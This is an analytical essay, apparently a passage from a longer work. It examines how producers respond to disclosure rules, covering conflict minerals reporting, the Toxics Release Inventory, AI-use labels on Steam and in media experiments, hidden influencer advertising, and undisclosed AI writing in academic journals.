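Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo had been taxing or controlling mines that produced tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Congress could not regulate the mines, so in Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it required companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate their supply chains for these minerals. It hoped publicity would push the companies away from minerals that funded violence.

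Under the SEC's rule, a company whose products need any of the four metals, in any quantity, must first make a reasonable inquiry into where the metals came from. If it has no reason to think they came from Congo or the nine countries bordering it, or if they came from scrap, it only has to file a short form. Otherwise, it must trace the supply chain further and publish a conflict minerals report.

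The original 2012 rule required a company at the last stage to state whether each product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". For the first two years, or four for small companies, it could instead answer "undeterminable". In April 2014, weeks before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court held that making companies condemn their own products with the "not been found" wording violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then told companies that they didn't have to use any of the labels and would need an outside audit only if they chose to call a product "conflict free".

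That removed the stigmatizing words but still required companies to describe an investigation. Yong Kim and Gerald Davis analysed the first reports, from more than 1,300 companies, in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (2016). Almost 80% of the companies admitted that they could not determine their minerals' country of origin, and only 1% could certify with confidence that the minerals were conflict-free.

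The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied a random sample of filings for the same year and reached a lower figure, estimating that 67% of companies could not tell whether their minerals came from the Congo region. None could establish whether the minerals had financed armed groups, which was what Congress cared about. In later reports, the GAO estimated that the share able to say whether their minerals came from the region rose from 30% to 49% in the second year and to 56% by 2018. So companies did learn something, but a large minority still filed reports without an answer.

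### Ignorance or strategy?

Much of this ignorance was probably genuine. A phone maker buys components from firms that buy parts from other firms, and several steps back, a smelter melts together ore from many mines. After that, no test of the metal can show where it came from. Kim and Davis found that companies with large, dispersed supply chains and businesses in many countries were less likely to declare their products conflict-free, which fits the idea that they couldn't trace their metals to the source.

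But whether a company knows where its minerals come from also depends on how hard it looks. Intel announced in January 2014 that its new microprocessors contained no conflict minerals, after years of work with the smelters that supplied it. A less determined company could send questionnaires to its suppliers, receive incomplete replies, and report truthfully that it could not determine the origin. That report does it little harm, because investors read dozens of similar statements and have no reason to single it out. Looking harder might turn up worse news, so the company has an incentive not to. The drug company that runs fewer studies because it must publish the results has the same incentive.

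A company can be strategically ambiguous even when every sentence in its report is accurate. It describes its inquiry at length, but in wording as generic as the boilerplate statements about AI that now accompany some research papers, so the reader learns only that it inquired. Readers cannot tell from the reports alone which companies tried hard and which did not.

### The mines that buyers left

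Companies also had a simpler way to keep their reports short, which was to buy minerals from elsewhere. If a metal came from Australia or Peru, the inquiry ended at the first stage. The rule did not ban Congolese minerals, but a buyer that avoided the region escaped most of the paperwork, even if the mine it stopped buying from had no connection with any armed group.

Buyers started to leave before the SEC had finished writing the rule. In April 2011, many smelters stopped accepting ore from the region unless it had a tag showing a conflict-free origin, which most Congolese mines had no way to get. Miners called this an embargo. The Congolese government had also banned mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, so researchers cannot attribute the whole collapse in trade to the American law.

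The law seems to have harmed the people it was meant to protect. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018) compared areas of eastern Congo with different numbers of mines before and after the law. In a territory with an average number of gold mines, the incidence of battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) also found that looting increased and battles moved towards gold-mining areas. Armed groups that had lived by taxing tin mines lost that income. They could still sell gold because it is easy to smuggle, and some turned to stealing from civilians.

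These are difference-in-differences estimates from a war zone, where other things also changed. Still, two research teams and the GAO all linked the rule to violence spreading around small gold mines. The GAO also concluded in 2024 that it had seen no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

Withdrawal from Congo is easy to mistake for success in a company's filing. A manufacturer that paid to trace its ore to a peaceful Congolese mine and one that stopped buying ore from Central Africa can both report that they finance no armed groups, but only the first has done anything for the miners.

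### Pollution that left the register

Reporting pollution as a number should leave a company less room for vagueness, but the number can fall for reasons unrelated to how much the company pollutes.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Each year, industrial plants with at least ten employees must report how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each plant's figures. The law sets no limit on the releases, so the inventory relies on embarrassment to get plants to reduce them.

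The inventory embarrassed companies. James Hamilton found in 1995 that those listed lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, the inventory's apparent success helped persuade legal scholars that disclosure was the "third wave" of environmental law.

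A plant has to report a chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. These thresholds apply to the amount that goes through the plant, while the public sees the amount that escapes. Suppose a factory cleans metal parts with 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 3,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,900. The true fall is 100 pounds. The inventory shows a fall of 3,000, because the factory no longer has to report:

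reported fall = true fall + releases that continue unreported

3,000 = 100 + 2,900

A factory can also deliberately drop below the reporting threshold. One that uses 18,000 pounds of a single solvent could switch to 9,000 pounds each of two and report neither.

In *What Do We Really Know?*, Lori Bennear (2008) found that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. State law there makes plants report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, so she could see how close plants were to the thresholds before they stopped reporting.

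That is an upper estimate for one state, and it does not measure cheating, because some plants that dropped out had cut their use of a chemical substantially and some may have closed. Suppose reported releases halved, from 100 tons to 50. If 40% of that fall were due only to the reporting thresholds, 20 of the 50 missing tons would still be entering the air and water. The other 30 would be a real reduction, provided the plants measured correctly.

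A plant can report lower emissions without polluting less, because many plants estimate their releases with formulas and can change the formula. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the monitors' readings. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested that some plants were not reporting accurately.

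Companies also made real reductions. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose share prices had fallen most when the inventory came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. A company might shrink its numbers on paper to please investors, but paper changes seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The EPA responded by lowering the reporting thresholds for some of the most persistent poisons. From 2001, a plant had to report lead once it handled 100 pounds a year, down from thousands. In 2006 the agency loosened the rules by letting more plants file a short form without quantities, but Congress reversed that change in 2009.

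### What each rule rewarded

Producers in all four cases responded to particular features of the rules. The table lists the feature that mattered most in each case and a change that would weaken the incentive.

| Rule | Feature that shaped the response | Response | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame declaration | An undeclared trace can lead to a recall, a declared ingredient can't | Over-disclosure, by adding the allergen | A threshold for traces |
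| Proposition 65 | Companies risk lawsuits for a missing warning, not for a needless one | Over-disclosure | Naming the chemical, as from 2028 |
| Conflict minerals | "We could not determine" is an acceptable answer, and buying elsewhere ends the inquiry | Strategic ambiguity and avoidance | A time limit on not knowing |
| Toxics Release Inventory | The threshold applies to use, the published figure to releases | A fall partly on paper | Lower thresholds, or one based on releases |

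A threshold would probably have kept sesame out of some bread, because a bakery would have had to clean its equipment until little sesame remained, which is what allergic people want. The inventory's thresholds allowed pollution to go unreported, because a factory can fall below one by using slightly less of a chemical and may still release nearly as much.

Penalties don't always prevent over-disclosure, because a producer can sometimes make a false disclosure true. The FDA can punish a bakery that declares sesame it doesn't use, but the bakery can comply by adding sesame. A California manufacturer couldn't sensibly do the same, since adding a carcinogen to a pet bed to justify a warning would bring far worse trouble than a lawsuit over a missing one. A penalty for false warnings might therefore work better in California than it has for bread.

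The SEC's original rule let most companies call their minerals "undeterminable" for only two years, after which they would have had to use the harsher description. The court ruled before any company reached that limit. Some companies would presumably have paid to trace their ore, and others, judging by what the smelters did in 2011, would have bought it elsewhere.

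## Does an AI label cost a producer enough to matter?

An AI label seems to cost some producers nothing and others a large share of their sales. Producers will only try to avoid a label that hurts them, so the size of the loss matters more than whether people dislike AI in principle. That loss is hard to measure. The largest estimates come from markets, where products made with AI differ from other products in many ways besides the label. Experiments isolate the label's effect better, but they mostly record opinions and likes and seldom purchases.

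The best-documented market is Steam, Valve's online store for computer games. For nearly three years, developers there have had to declare their AI use, and each game's public reviews give a rough idea of how it sold.

### From 1.7% of new games to half

Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to say whether a game contains AI-generated material and to describe it in their own words on the store page. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, the form separates material made in advance, such as artwork, from material an AI system generates during play. Developers who use live generation must also explain what stops the system from producing anything illegal.

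McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, reports more than 63,000 releases since then. The share of new games carrying the label rose from 1.7% in the first month to 26.4% by October 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Estimates for all of 2025 mostly fall between a fifth and a quarter. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, cite 20%.

The same count gives 24%, according to *Steam新作の生成AI使用、26年10月は「約半数」が開示* (松本, 2026), a Japanese article that also lists what developers say they used AI for. They report using it for art in 63% of labelled games, for text and translation in 30%, and for the store page or other marketing in 26%. In 8%, the AI material appears only on the store page. The same label can therefore appear on a game whose pictures were all AI-generated and on one whose only AI material is an advertising banner.

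### Labelled games get lower ratings

Players rate AI-labelled games lower in every comparison, but the size of the gap depends on which games they are compared with. 松本 gives average ratings for all releases with at least 50 reviews. The market research firm Game Oracle looked at paid games from 2025 with at least 100 reviews, and its scores are reported in Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, pooled 508,192 English-language reviews.

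| Source | Labelled games, positive | Other games, positive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game Oracle | 84.6% | 88.3% | 3.7 |
| 松本 | 77% | 83% | 6 |
| Madanamootoo and Alla | 85.9% | 97.8% | 11.9 |
| Bazzaz and Cooper | 68.4% | 86.3% | 17.9 |

The two wide gaps come from unusual comparison groups. Bazzaz and Cooper compared labelled games with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which designers write rules that build levels at random. Players have learned to like the technique, so few ordinary games would compare well with these. Madanamootoo and Alla took their unlabelled games from a set in which every game scored above 80%, and they don't attribute the gap to the label or to quality. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that makes AI planning tools for game developers and presumably wants games made with AI to look good, but the two are right not to draw either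 conclusion.

That word list came from *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, in which Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) used it to look for criticism of AI in negative reviews. They found AI-related words at a rate of 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones. The list included "lazy" and "soulless", which players say about plenty of bad games, and this helps explain the high rate for unlabelled games. Only 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews to include, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3 points higher for unlabelled games to 13 points higher for labelled ones. Wiesinger and colleagues do not claim that the label caused the difference.

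Ratings also leave out everyone who saw the label and didn't buy. Ross Burton of Game Oracle tried to account for them by estimating sales. Only developers know their sales figures, so Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, used the number of reviews in a game's first month as a stand-in. The sample was 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% carried the label. Labelled games typically got about four reviews and unlabelled ones about seven, according to Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals*. The gap did not shrink when Burton adjusted for the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* gives the result as about 53% fewer reviews for developers who use AI.

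### Is it the label or the game?

Losing half a game's sales would be a strong reason to hide AI use if the label caused the loss. But any buyers who dislike the AI art itself will dislike it with or without a label. Developers' incentive to evade disclosure therefore depends only on the sales they would recover by hiding their AI use.

Much of the gap probably comes from who uses AI. Among 2026 releases, 47% of games with fewer than ten reviews carry the label, against 14% of those with a thousand or more. AI lets people who can't afford artists publish games that would otherwise not exist, and most of these games were never going to sell. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* attributes 60% to 90% of the growth in monthly releases to games using AI and finds that almost none of them make money. One labelled game described in PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* is a $100 visual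 novel with AI-generated images throughout, and if it sold poorly, the label is unlikely to be the main reason.

Another part comes from the games themselves. Bazzaz and Cooper's team read 600 reviews that mention AI, deliberately choosing more negative ones because these explain more. Players complained of extra fingers, robotic voices and apparently unchecked translations, all of which a buyer can notice without a label.

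By a rough calculation from their figures, open hostility to AI explains little of the rating gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews of labelled games mention AI, and just under half of those recommend the game. Removing them would raise the recommendation rate from 68.4% to about 69.3%, leaving nearly the whole gap. Some reviewers may resent the AI without mentioning it, but the simpler explanation is that the labelled games were worse or the comparison games were unusually good.

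Some reviewers did object to AI on principle, writing that they had enjoyed a game but were voting against it so as not to encourage the use of AI. These votes hurt the producer, and no improvement in the artwork would prevent them.

Burton tested how easily an unmeasured factor could explain the 53% loss of reviews. According to PC Gamer, such a factor would have to nearly triple the odds that a developer uses AI and also cut reviews by 22%. Lack of money could plausibly do both, and Notebookcheck notes that the analysis could not measure budget, marketing or quality. The test is also hard to interpret, because a single yes-or-no factor that cuts a game's reviews by 22% could never account for a 53% loss.

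The estimate also depends on developers obeying the rule. Burton reasons that few would risk their main source of income by lying to Valve. But if the more successful studios are the ones that don't disclose their AI use, their games count as unlabelled and make the gap look wider. The low share of labels among popular games could mean that these studios use less AI, that they replace AI-made content before release, or that they don't disclose it. Nobody has worked out how much each explanation contributes.

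Burton found no penalty for low-quality games and the largest penalty for accomplished developers, whose sales fall by 40% to 60% according to Windows Central's *A hater community trying to kill the game*. This looks like an effect of the label, since established studios, unlike hobbyists, have an audience to lose. It could also mean that established studios turn to AI when a project is already in trouble. The 53% figure is therefore probably closer to an upper bound than to the label's actual cost.

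### The "Scarlet Letter" and the rewritten form

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, has made the developers' complaint most loudly. He calls the label a "Scarlet Letter" that attracts people who want a game to fail, and says developers can't avoid it because they need Steam to be noticed. Epic runs a competing store and sells game-making software with built-in AI tools, so it gains if players stop minding AI. Sweeney also argues that AI helps smaller studios compete with giants and that the label takes this help away. Burton's results only partly support this argument, because the weakest games lost nothing.

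Many people in the industry disagree with Sweeney. GamesRadar+'s *Steam's required AI disclosure is the right move* quotes developers who want to keep the rule. In a March 2026 survey described in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026), 88.4% of game workers supported disclosure.

In January 2026 Valve rewrote its AI disclosure form. Developers now have to declare only AI material that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", along with AI marketing material. They no longer have to declare coding assistants and other tools that merely save time. Bazzaz and Cooper present the change as a response to the backlash from developers. PC Gamer attributes it to a more practical problem: nearly every professional program now includes some AI, and developers could not tell what they had to declare. Close to half of the workers in the March survey disagreed with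 exempting AI that players never see.

The share of new games carrying the label almost doubled in the months after the form became narrower. The change may still have exempted many developers from disclosure. Under the old wording, a studio that used AI only to write code would have had to disclose it.

Some studios now seem to disclose more than they must. The Steam page for a remake of *Tomb Raider* said its developers had used AI tools for early exploration and temporary content, and Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* (2026) describes the angry reaction. The new form did not require the notice if none of that material is in the finished game. Larian, the studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, faced similar anger over using AI for early concepts and quickly backed down, according to Windows Central. Other studios could conclude that a careful, truthful notice about minor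 use is a bad idea.

Many studios choose vague wording instead. Chen reports that studios have converged on a stock sentence saying that some content was "created with the assistance of generative AI tools and was then reviewed." Players can't learn from it which pictures were made with AI, how many there were, or what the review involved. Bazzaz and Cooper cite Zhang's analysis of 584 disclosures from 2024, which ranged from one vague phrase to detailed explanations.

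Vague disclosures are also risky because players check them. One developer said it had used AI only for reference and inspiration, but a reviewer pointed to hands with three fingers. Others compared old copies of store pages to see when a notice had appeared. Bazzaz and Cooper also cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people trusted someone who disclosed AI use less than someone who didn't, and trusted someone exposed by a third party least of all. The model by Wu, Zhang and Mehra likewise assumes that creators lose more if they are caught than if they disclose.

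Steam has no filter that lets shoppers hide all labelled games, although players have asked for one and the rival store itch.io recently added one. A filter would make the label cost developers more, even with the same wording, because they would lose shoppers who now never scroll down far enough to read it.

### The same work with and without a label

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different games by showing people the same thing and changing only what they are told about it. The results for art are fairly consistent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, review a series of studies in which people liked a painting less, and thought it less beautiful and less valuable, when told that AI had made it. Raj, Berg and Seamans found a similar, persistent penalty for creative work, which they attribute to people feeling that the work is less authentic.

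Chen, Zhu and Zheng also analysed an online test that used unlabelled pictures. Readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human, then named a favourite. Among 9,152 people, a picture was 22.1 percentage points more likely to be judged human-made if it was that person's favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% had picked an AI-made favourite, and many of them believed a person had made it. The data can't show whether people liked pictures because they seemed human or thought them human because they liked them. Either way, an unlabelled AI picture can appeal to people who would probably rate it lower if they knew it was AI-made, so a label could reduce its appeal.

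On social media the loss looks smaller. In a *Journal of Consumer Research* study whose working paper was titled *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared reactions to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure of AI use compulsory. They also ran preregistered experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement, and Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* puts the drop in likes at 7% to 8%. People assumed that the creator had put in less effort, and they felt less connected to the creator. The loss shrank when creators showed that they had worked hard.

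Studies of short videos have had mixed results. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes one in which disclosure lowered viewers' opinion of a video's quality but raised engagement. People may well comment on a video because it is artificial, and a creator whose income depends on engagement would not mind.

Advertisers appear to lose the least from AI labels. TV Technology's *Study* reports a 2026 test in which the research company MediaScience showed video advertisements to 900 Americans, with a text label in the opening seconds, a text label slightly later, a text label throughout, an icon throughout, or no label. None of the labels significantly changed brand choice, liking for the ad or perceived quality. Viewers noticed the text labels and remembered those ads better. They liked the icon best, but it did the least to make them aware of the AI.

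The result deserves some caution because the test could easily have missed a loss the size of TikTok's. If MediaScience split its respondents evenly, each group had 180 people, and chance alone can produce a gap of nine or ten points between groups that small on a yes-or-no measure such as brand choice. Another reason for caution is that MediaScience developed an AI video platform that took part in the study.

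A larger experiment on political arguments found no significant effect either. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) reports that researchers showed about 1,500 Americans a short AI-written argument on one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Most people believed the label, but it made no significant difference to their support for the policy, how accurate they thought the argument was, or whether they would share it.

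### When the label hurts

These results conflict less than they seem, because buyers infer different things from the label in different markets. Someone choosing a painting or following a creator partly wants a person's skill and attention, and "AI-generated" suggests there was less of it. Kickstarter backers pay for a creator's promise, and Wang's estimate of a 39.8% loss there is the largest outside Steam. The quality of an argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, and few viewers assume that an advertisement was made for love of the work.

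The effect of a label also depends on its wording. The Stanford researchers' label described the AI as an expert, which is a compliment. Altay and Gilardi's plain label on headlines lowered both belief and sharing, but news also differs from policy arguments because readers usually can't check it by thinking it over. A small icon may not hurt a producer because few people notice it, but then it also informs few people.

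The loss also depends on what the audience expected. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a large field experiment on virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that advertise on social media. Highly realistic characters with a disclosure put many consumers off, but the reverse was true among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before. The Steam estimates all date from when a minority of new games carried the label. Players who now see it on half of new games may care less, or they may care more if most of the labeled games they see are bad.

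Whether the loss is worth avoiding also depends on how much the producer expects to earn. Suppose a hobbyist expects to earn $2,000 from a game and the label would halve that. Hiring an artist to replace the AI pictures would probably cost more than the $1,000 loss, so the hobbyist accepts the label. A studio that expects to earn $2 million would lose $160,000 even if the label reduced its earnings by only 8%. That might be enough to pay for artists, and also enough to make it tempting to use AI without disclosing it. These incentives would produce the pattern on Steam, where the label is common among games that hardly anyone buys and rare among popular ones.

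A label can also change the work before any audience sees it. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes two experiments in which people made pictures with an image generator. When they expected to have to disclose this, most of them left the picture to the program because they feared that viewers would give them no credit. Viewers rated these pictures lower, whether or not they saw a label. If game developers behave the same way, some of the poor quality that players complain about on Steam results from the disclosure rule.

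## Do producers disclose what nobody can easily check?

Most producers don't disclose what nobody can easily check unless a form asks them directly, and then they mostly admit to uses that look harmless. People can't tell from a holiday photograph whether the hotel paid for it, or prove from a paragraph that a chatbot wrote it. Steam is an easier case because its developers must fill in a form and its players look for mistakes in the artwork.

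Paid posts on social media raised this problem years before generative AI did. Many countries require influencers to add a label such as "#ad" when a company pays them to promote a product. Followers often react less warmly to a post they know is an advertisement, so influencers have a reason to leave the label off, and usually only they and the company know about the payment.

### Germany starts fining influencers

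In October 2016 Germany's state media authorities announced that the rules for labelling advertisements in traditional media also applied to social media. Fines followed in 2017, including one of more than €10,000 for a fitness YouTuber. Spain had no comparable rules, so *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) compares German Instagram influencers with Spanish ones in a difference-in-differences study. After the change, German influencers labelled many more posts, but they also published 12% more sponsored content, and followers saw a larger share of hidden advertisements. In Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*, Mitchell says that the proportion of unlabelled posts that companies had probably paid for rose by 10%.

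Labelled advertisements are easy to count, because a computer can search captions for "#ad" and similar words. In a 2021 draft, Ershov and Mitchell used two methods to look for the hidden ones. The first flagged any post with commercial wording, such as a discount code, a link to a shop or one of nearly 1,000 brand names. For the second, they trained software on about 300,000 German posts from 2018, deleting the disclosure words so that it had to learn what other language the labelled posts shared. The software then flagged every post that resembled them, labelled or not.

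The software's four versions missed between 18% and 28% of the labelled advertisements. Their error rates imply that the strictest version also flagged about a third of the unlabelled posts, and the loosest well over half. Some of those posts were hidden advertisements and the rest were flagged by mistake, but nobody can say how many there were of each.

The estimated amount of hidden advertising is therefore very uncertain. The estimated change is more reliable, because subtracting the Spanish change from the German one cancels errors that are equally common in both countries. The errors would not cancel if German captions had become more commercial for some unrelated reason.

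Some cautious German influencers may also have labelled posts that nobody had paid for, because one lower court held that anyone who had ever used an account commercially had to label every post as advertising. A higher court overturned that ruling. Ershov and Mitchell did not try to measure over-disclosure.

### How labels can encourage hidden advertising

Ershov and Mitchell explain the rise in hidden advertising with a model in which labelling some advertisements makes the remaining posts seem more credible. Suppose an influencer publishes 100 posts, of which 30 are unlabelled advertisements. Followers who know the ratio are equally suspicious of every post. If a new rule leads the influencer to label 15 of the advertisements, only 15 of the other 85 posts, or about 18%, are advertisements. Followers then have reason to trust unlabelled posts more, so hidden advertisements get a better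 reception and the influencer has a reason to publish more of them.

Labelled advertisements get a worse reception, which discourages advertising, so the model alone can't predict the overall effect. The data fit the effect in the model that encourages advertising. After the German change, hidden advertisements gained likes relative to ordinary posts, although likes and comments fell overall. Mitchell also suggests a simpler reason for the extra advertising, that companies may have to buy more advertisements because each one gets less attention.

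Unraveling cannot fix this, because it requires followers to assume the worst about unlabelled posts. Most posts have no label because nobody paid for them, so a sceptical follower would have to distrust every unlabelled post, including ordinary holiday photographs.

Mitchell proposes letting influencers and brands choose whether to be regulated. Those who opted in would have to label their advertisements, and followers could trust their other posts. Those who stayed out would have to say so, but would face no fines. As Mitchell acknowledges, nobody has tested the idea in practice.

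### Nineteen million unlabelled advertisements

Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, estimated that 96% of paid posts on Twitter had no label disclosing the promotion. They collected more than 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands, and 773,393 of them had a label.

They had no sample of known hidden advertisements to train their software on, so they used labelled advertisements as a substitute. For ordinary posts, they chose unlabelled ones that contained an everyday phrase such as "laugh out loud" and none of the commonest advertising phrases. When they tested the software on posts it had not seen, it flagged 89.2% of the advertisements and, wrongly, 8.2% of the ordinary posts. It then flagged 24% of the remaining unlabelled posts. Some of these had to be false alarms, so the researchers corrected the figure. In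 terms of advertisements, the correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

(0.240 − 0.082) ÷ (0.892 − 0.082) ≈ 0.195

This works out at about 19 million hidden advertisements.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the test posts. A fan who is excited about a sale may use the same words as someone the shop has paid, and the software has no access to the contract. Ershov and colleagues therefore trained another version that was bound to undercount hidden advertisements, and it still estimated that 82% of paid posts had no label. A high figure is hard to avoid because Twitter had 130 unlabelled posts about these brands for every labelled one. Even if companies had paid for only 1% of the unlabelled posts, more than half of all the advertising would have been hidden.

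Affiliate links pay the person who posts them a commission on sales. Researchers can recognize these links without guessing from a post's wording, so they can check whether posts containing them carry a disclosure. Ershov and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found no disclosure on 93% of YouTube posts with such links and 95% of those on Pinterest.

The missing labels matter because readers can't reliably recognize ads without them. When Ershov and colleagues removed the labels from paid posts and showed the posts to regular Twitter users, 34% didn't recognize them as advertising.

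### What enforcement achieves

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires the label, but it learns about violations mainly from complaints. By the time of the Twitter study, it had fined one brand, the tea company Teami, $1 million, and had never fined an influencer. The share of the average brand's advertisements that were hidden fell only from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021. After the FTC told influencers in December 2019 to put the label at the start of a post, the label's position changed sharply for only nine of the 268 brands. Those nine, which included Disney and Best Buy, also began labeling more of their advertising.

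Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, monitors influencers directly. In 2021 it found that 65% of the advertisements on 122 Instagram accounts had no clear label. *ASA publishes new report on influencer transparency* (2025), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the same accounts had improved by 2024.

| Advertising studied | Enforcement | Share without a proper label |
|---|---|---|
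| Twitter posts about 268 brands, 2014–2021 | Warning letters, almost no fines | 96% |
| 100 American Instagram influencers | Warning letters, almost no fines | 88% |
| 122 British Instagram accounts, 2021 | Start of the regulator's monitoring | 65% |
| The same accounts, 2024 | Three years of monitoring | 51% |
| German Instagram influencers under the stricter rules | Fines | 40–60% |

Researchers measured these rates in different ways, so the table can't show how much enforcement achieved. But the British accounts improved while the ASA was monitoring them, and the ASA attributes part of the improvement to its monitoring. Warnings also seem to increase disclosure. *Regulatory warnings and endorsement disclosures on social media*, a study of nearly 150,000 Instagram posts, found that influencers who received an FTC notice disclosed more afterwards, and so did other influencers under the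 FTC's authority. Those who received a notice also got fewer likes and comments.

Some influencers use a vague label instead of the proper one. Lewis Silkin reports that a fifth of the undisclosed British advertisements carried a label such as "gifted" or "PR trip". The ASA has ruled that such words don't make it clear that a post is advertising, so this strategic ambiguity fails to meet even the rule's minimum.

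### Seventy-six papers out of 75,000

Academic authors face the same choice when they use AI to help write a paper. Editors and reviewers may think less of the work if they know about the AI, but they usually can't prove that the author used it.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. By January 2025, about 70% of the journals had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without compulsory disclosure. One of those two, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, says it doesn't require disclosure because its editors can't check it consistently.

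The policies made no visible difference to how much authors used AI, as signs of AI writing grew at statistically indistinguishable rates in journals with and without a policy. This is little evidence about whether authors were honest, since most of the policies permit AI and only ask authors to disclose it.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, about 0.1%, whose authors said they had used AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. But they estimate that AI use was by then 40 times as common as disclosure, which implies that AI was used in about 17% of papers.

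Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. This is little evidence that policies encourage disclosure, because about 70% of the journals had a policy, and the share would probably have been similar if authors had ignored the policies. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy, but the statistical test in the paper compared growth in AI use.

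### How to estimate AI use from adjectives

He and Bu estimated the proportion of AI writing in large groups of abstracts, without trying to identify individual AI-written papers. They compared the abstracts' adjectives with those typical of human and AI writing, then calculated which mixture of the two best fitted the data.

An invented example with one word shows the principle. Suppose "crucial" appears in 4% of abstracts by humans and 20% of abstracts by AI. If it appears in 8% of a journal's abstracts, the AI share, *a*, must satisfy:

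0.04 × (1 − a) + 0.20 × a = 0.08

The answer is a = 0.25, or a quarter of the abstracts. The real method uses all the adjectives at once and finds the share that makes the observed pattern most likely.

The method can mistake human writing for AI text. Writers in some technical fields, and many non-native English speakers, use formulaic phrases that can resemble AI text. People may also have picked up words from AI text and now use them themselves, which would raise the estimate. He and Bu checked their results against three other methods. Two agreed very closely, but they also count words, so they would probably share some of the same errors. The third, a commercial detector, agreed less well.

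The disclosure figure is shaky too. Only 4,513 of the papers that He and Bu searched date from 2025, so a rate of 0.43% in the first quarter means fewer than 20 papers, and the 40 to 1 ratio depends on them. More than half of the papers date from 2023, when many authors had probably never heard of an AI policy. He and Bu also report disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals want the statement elsewhere, and a few ask for it in a cover letter that readers never see.

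A second estimate suggests that AI use was at least common. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) took the fastest yearly growth of certain words before 2023, projected it to 2024 and compared the projection with the actual count. About 1.58 million papers in 2024 contained at least two words from a list of eight, against a projection of about 850,000. The surplus of roughly 730,000 is 12% of the year's papers. The same test on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which AI programs are not expected to favour, found a surplus of only 0.6%.

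Gray also cites a count of fewer than 500 papers that acknowledged AI in 2023 across two of the largest research databases. Even if AI use were only a quarter of what is estimated by Gray and by He and Bu, it would still be far more common than disclosure.

### Conferences that ask

Disclosure is far more common where conferences give authors an obvious place to put it. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found that 64% of 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, had a statement about AI. At EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, 40% of 3,216 accepted papers did.

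The conferences probably differ from the journals mainly in how they ask for disclosure. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use to the paper, and EMNLP let them answer in the submission checklist. Authors facing a blank box have to decide what to say, whereas journal authors who never read the guidelines can stay silent without making a decision.

Norms probably matter too. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey in which researchers in quantitative and experimental fields, including computer science, were more open both to using AI and to disclosing it. AI statements were also more familiar by the time of the conferences than in 2023. Sanctions probably explain less, since Mohapatra and Pruthi say that neither conference strictly enforced its policy. Nobody has tested the prompt by giving it to only half of a journal's authors.

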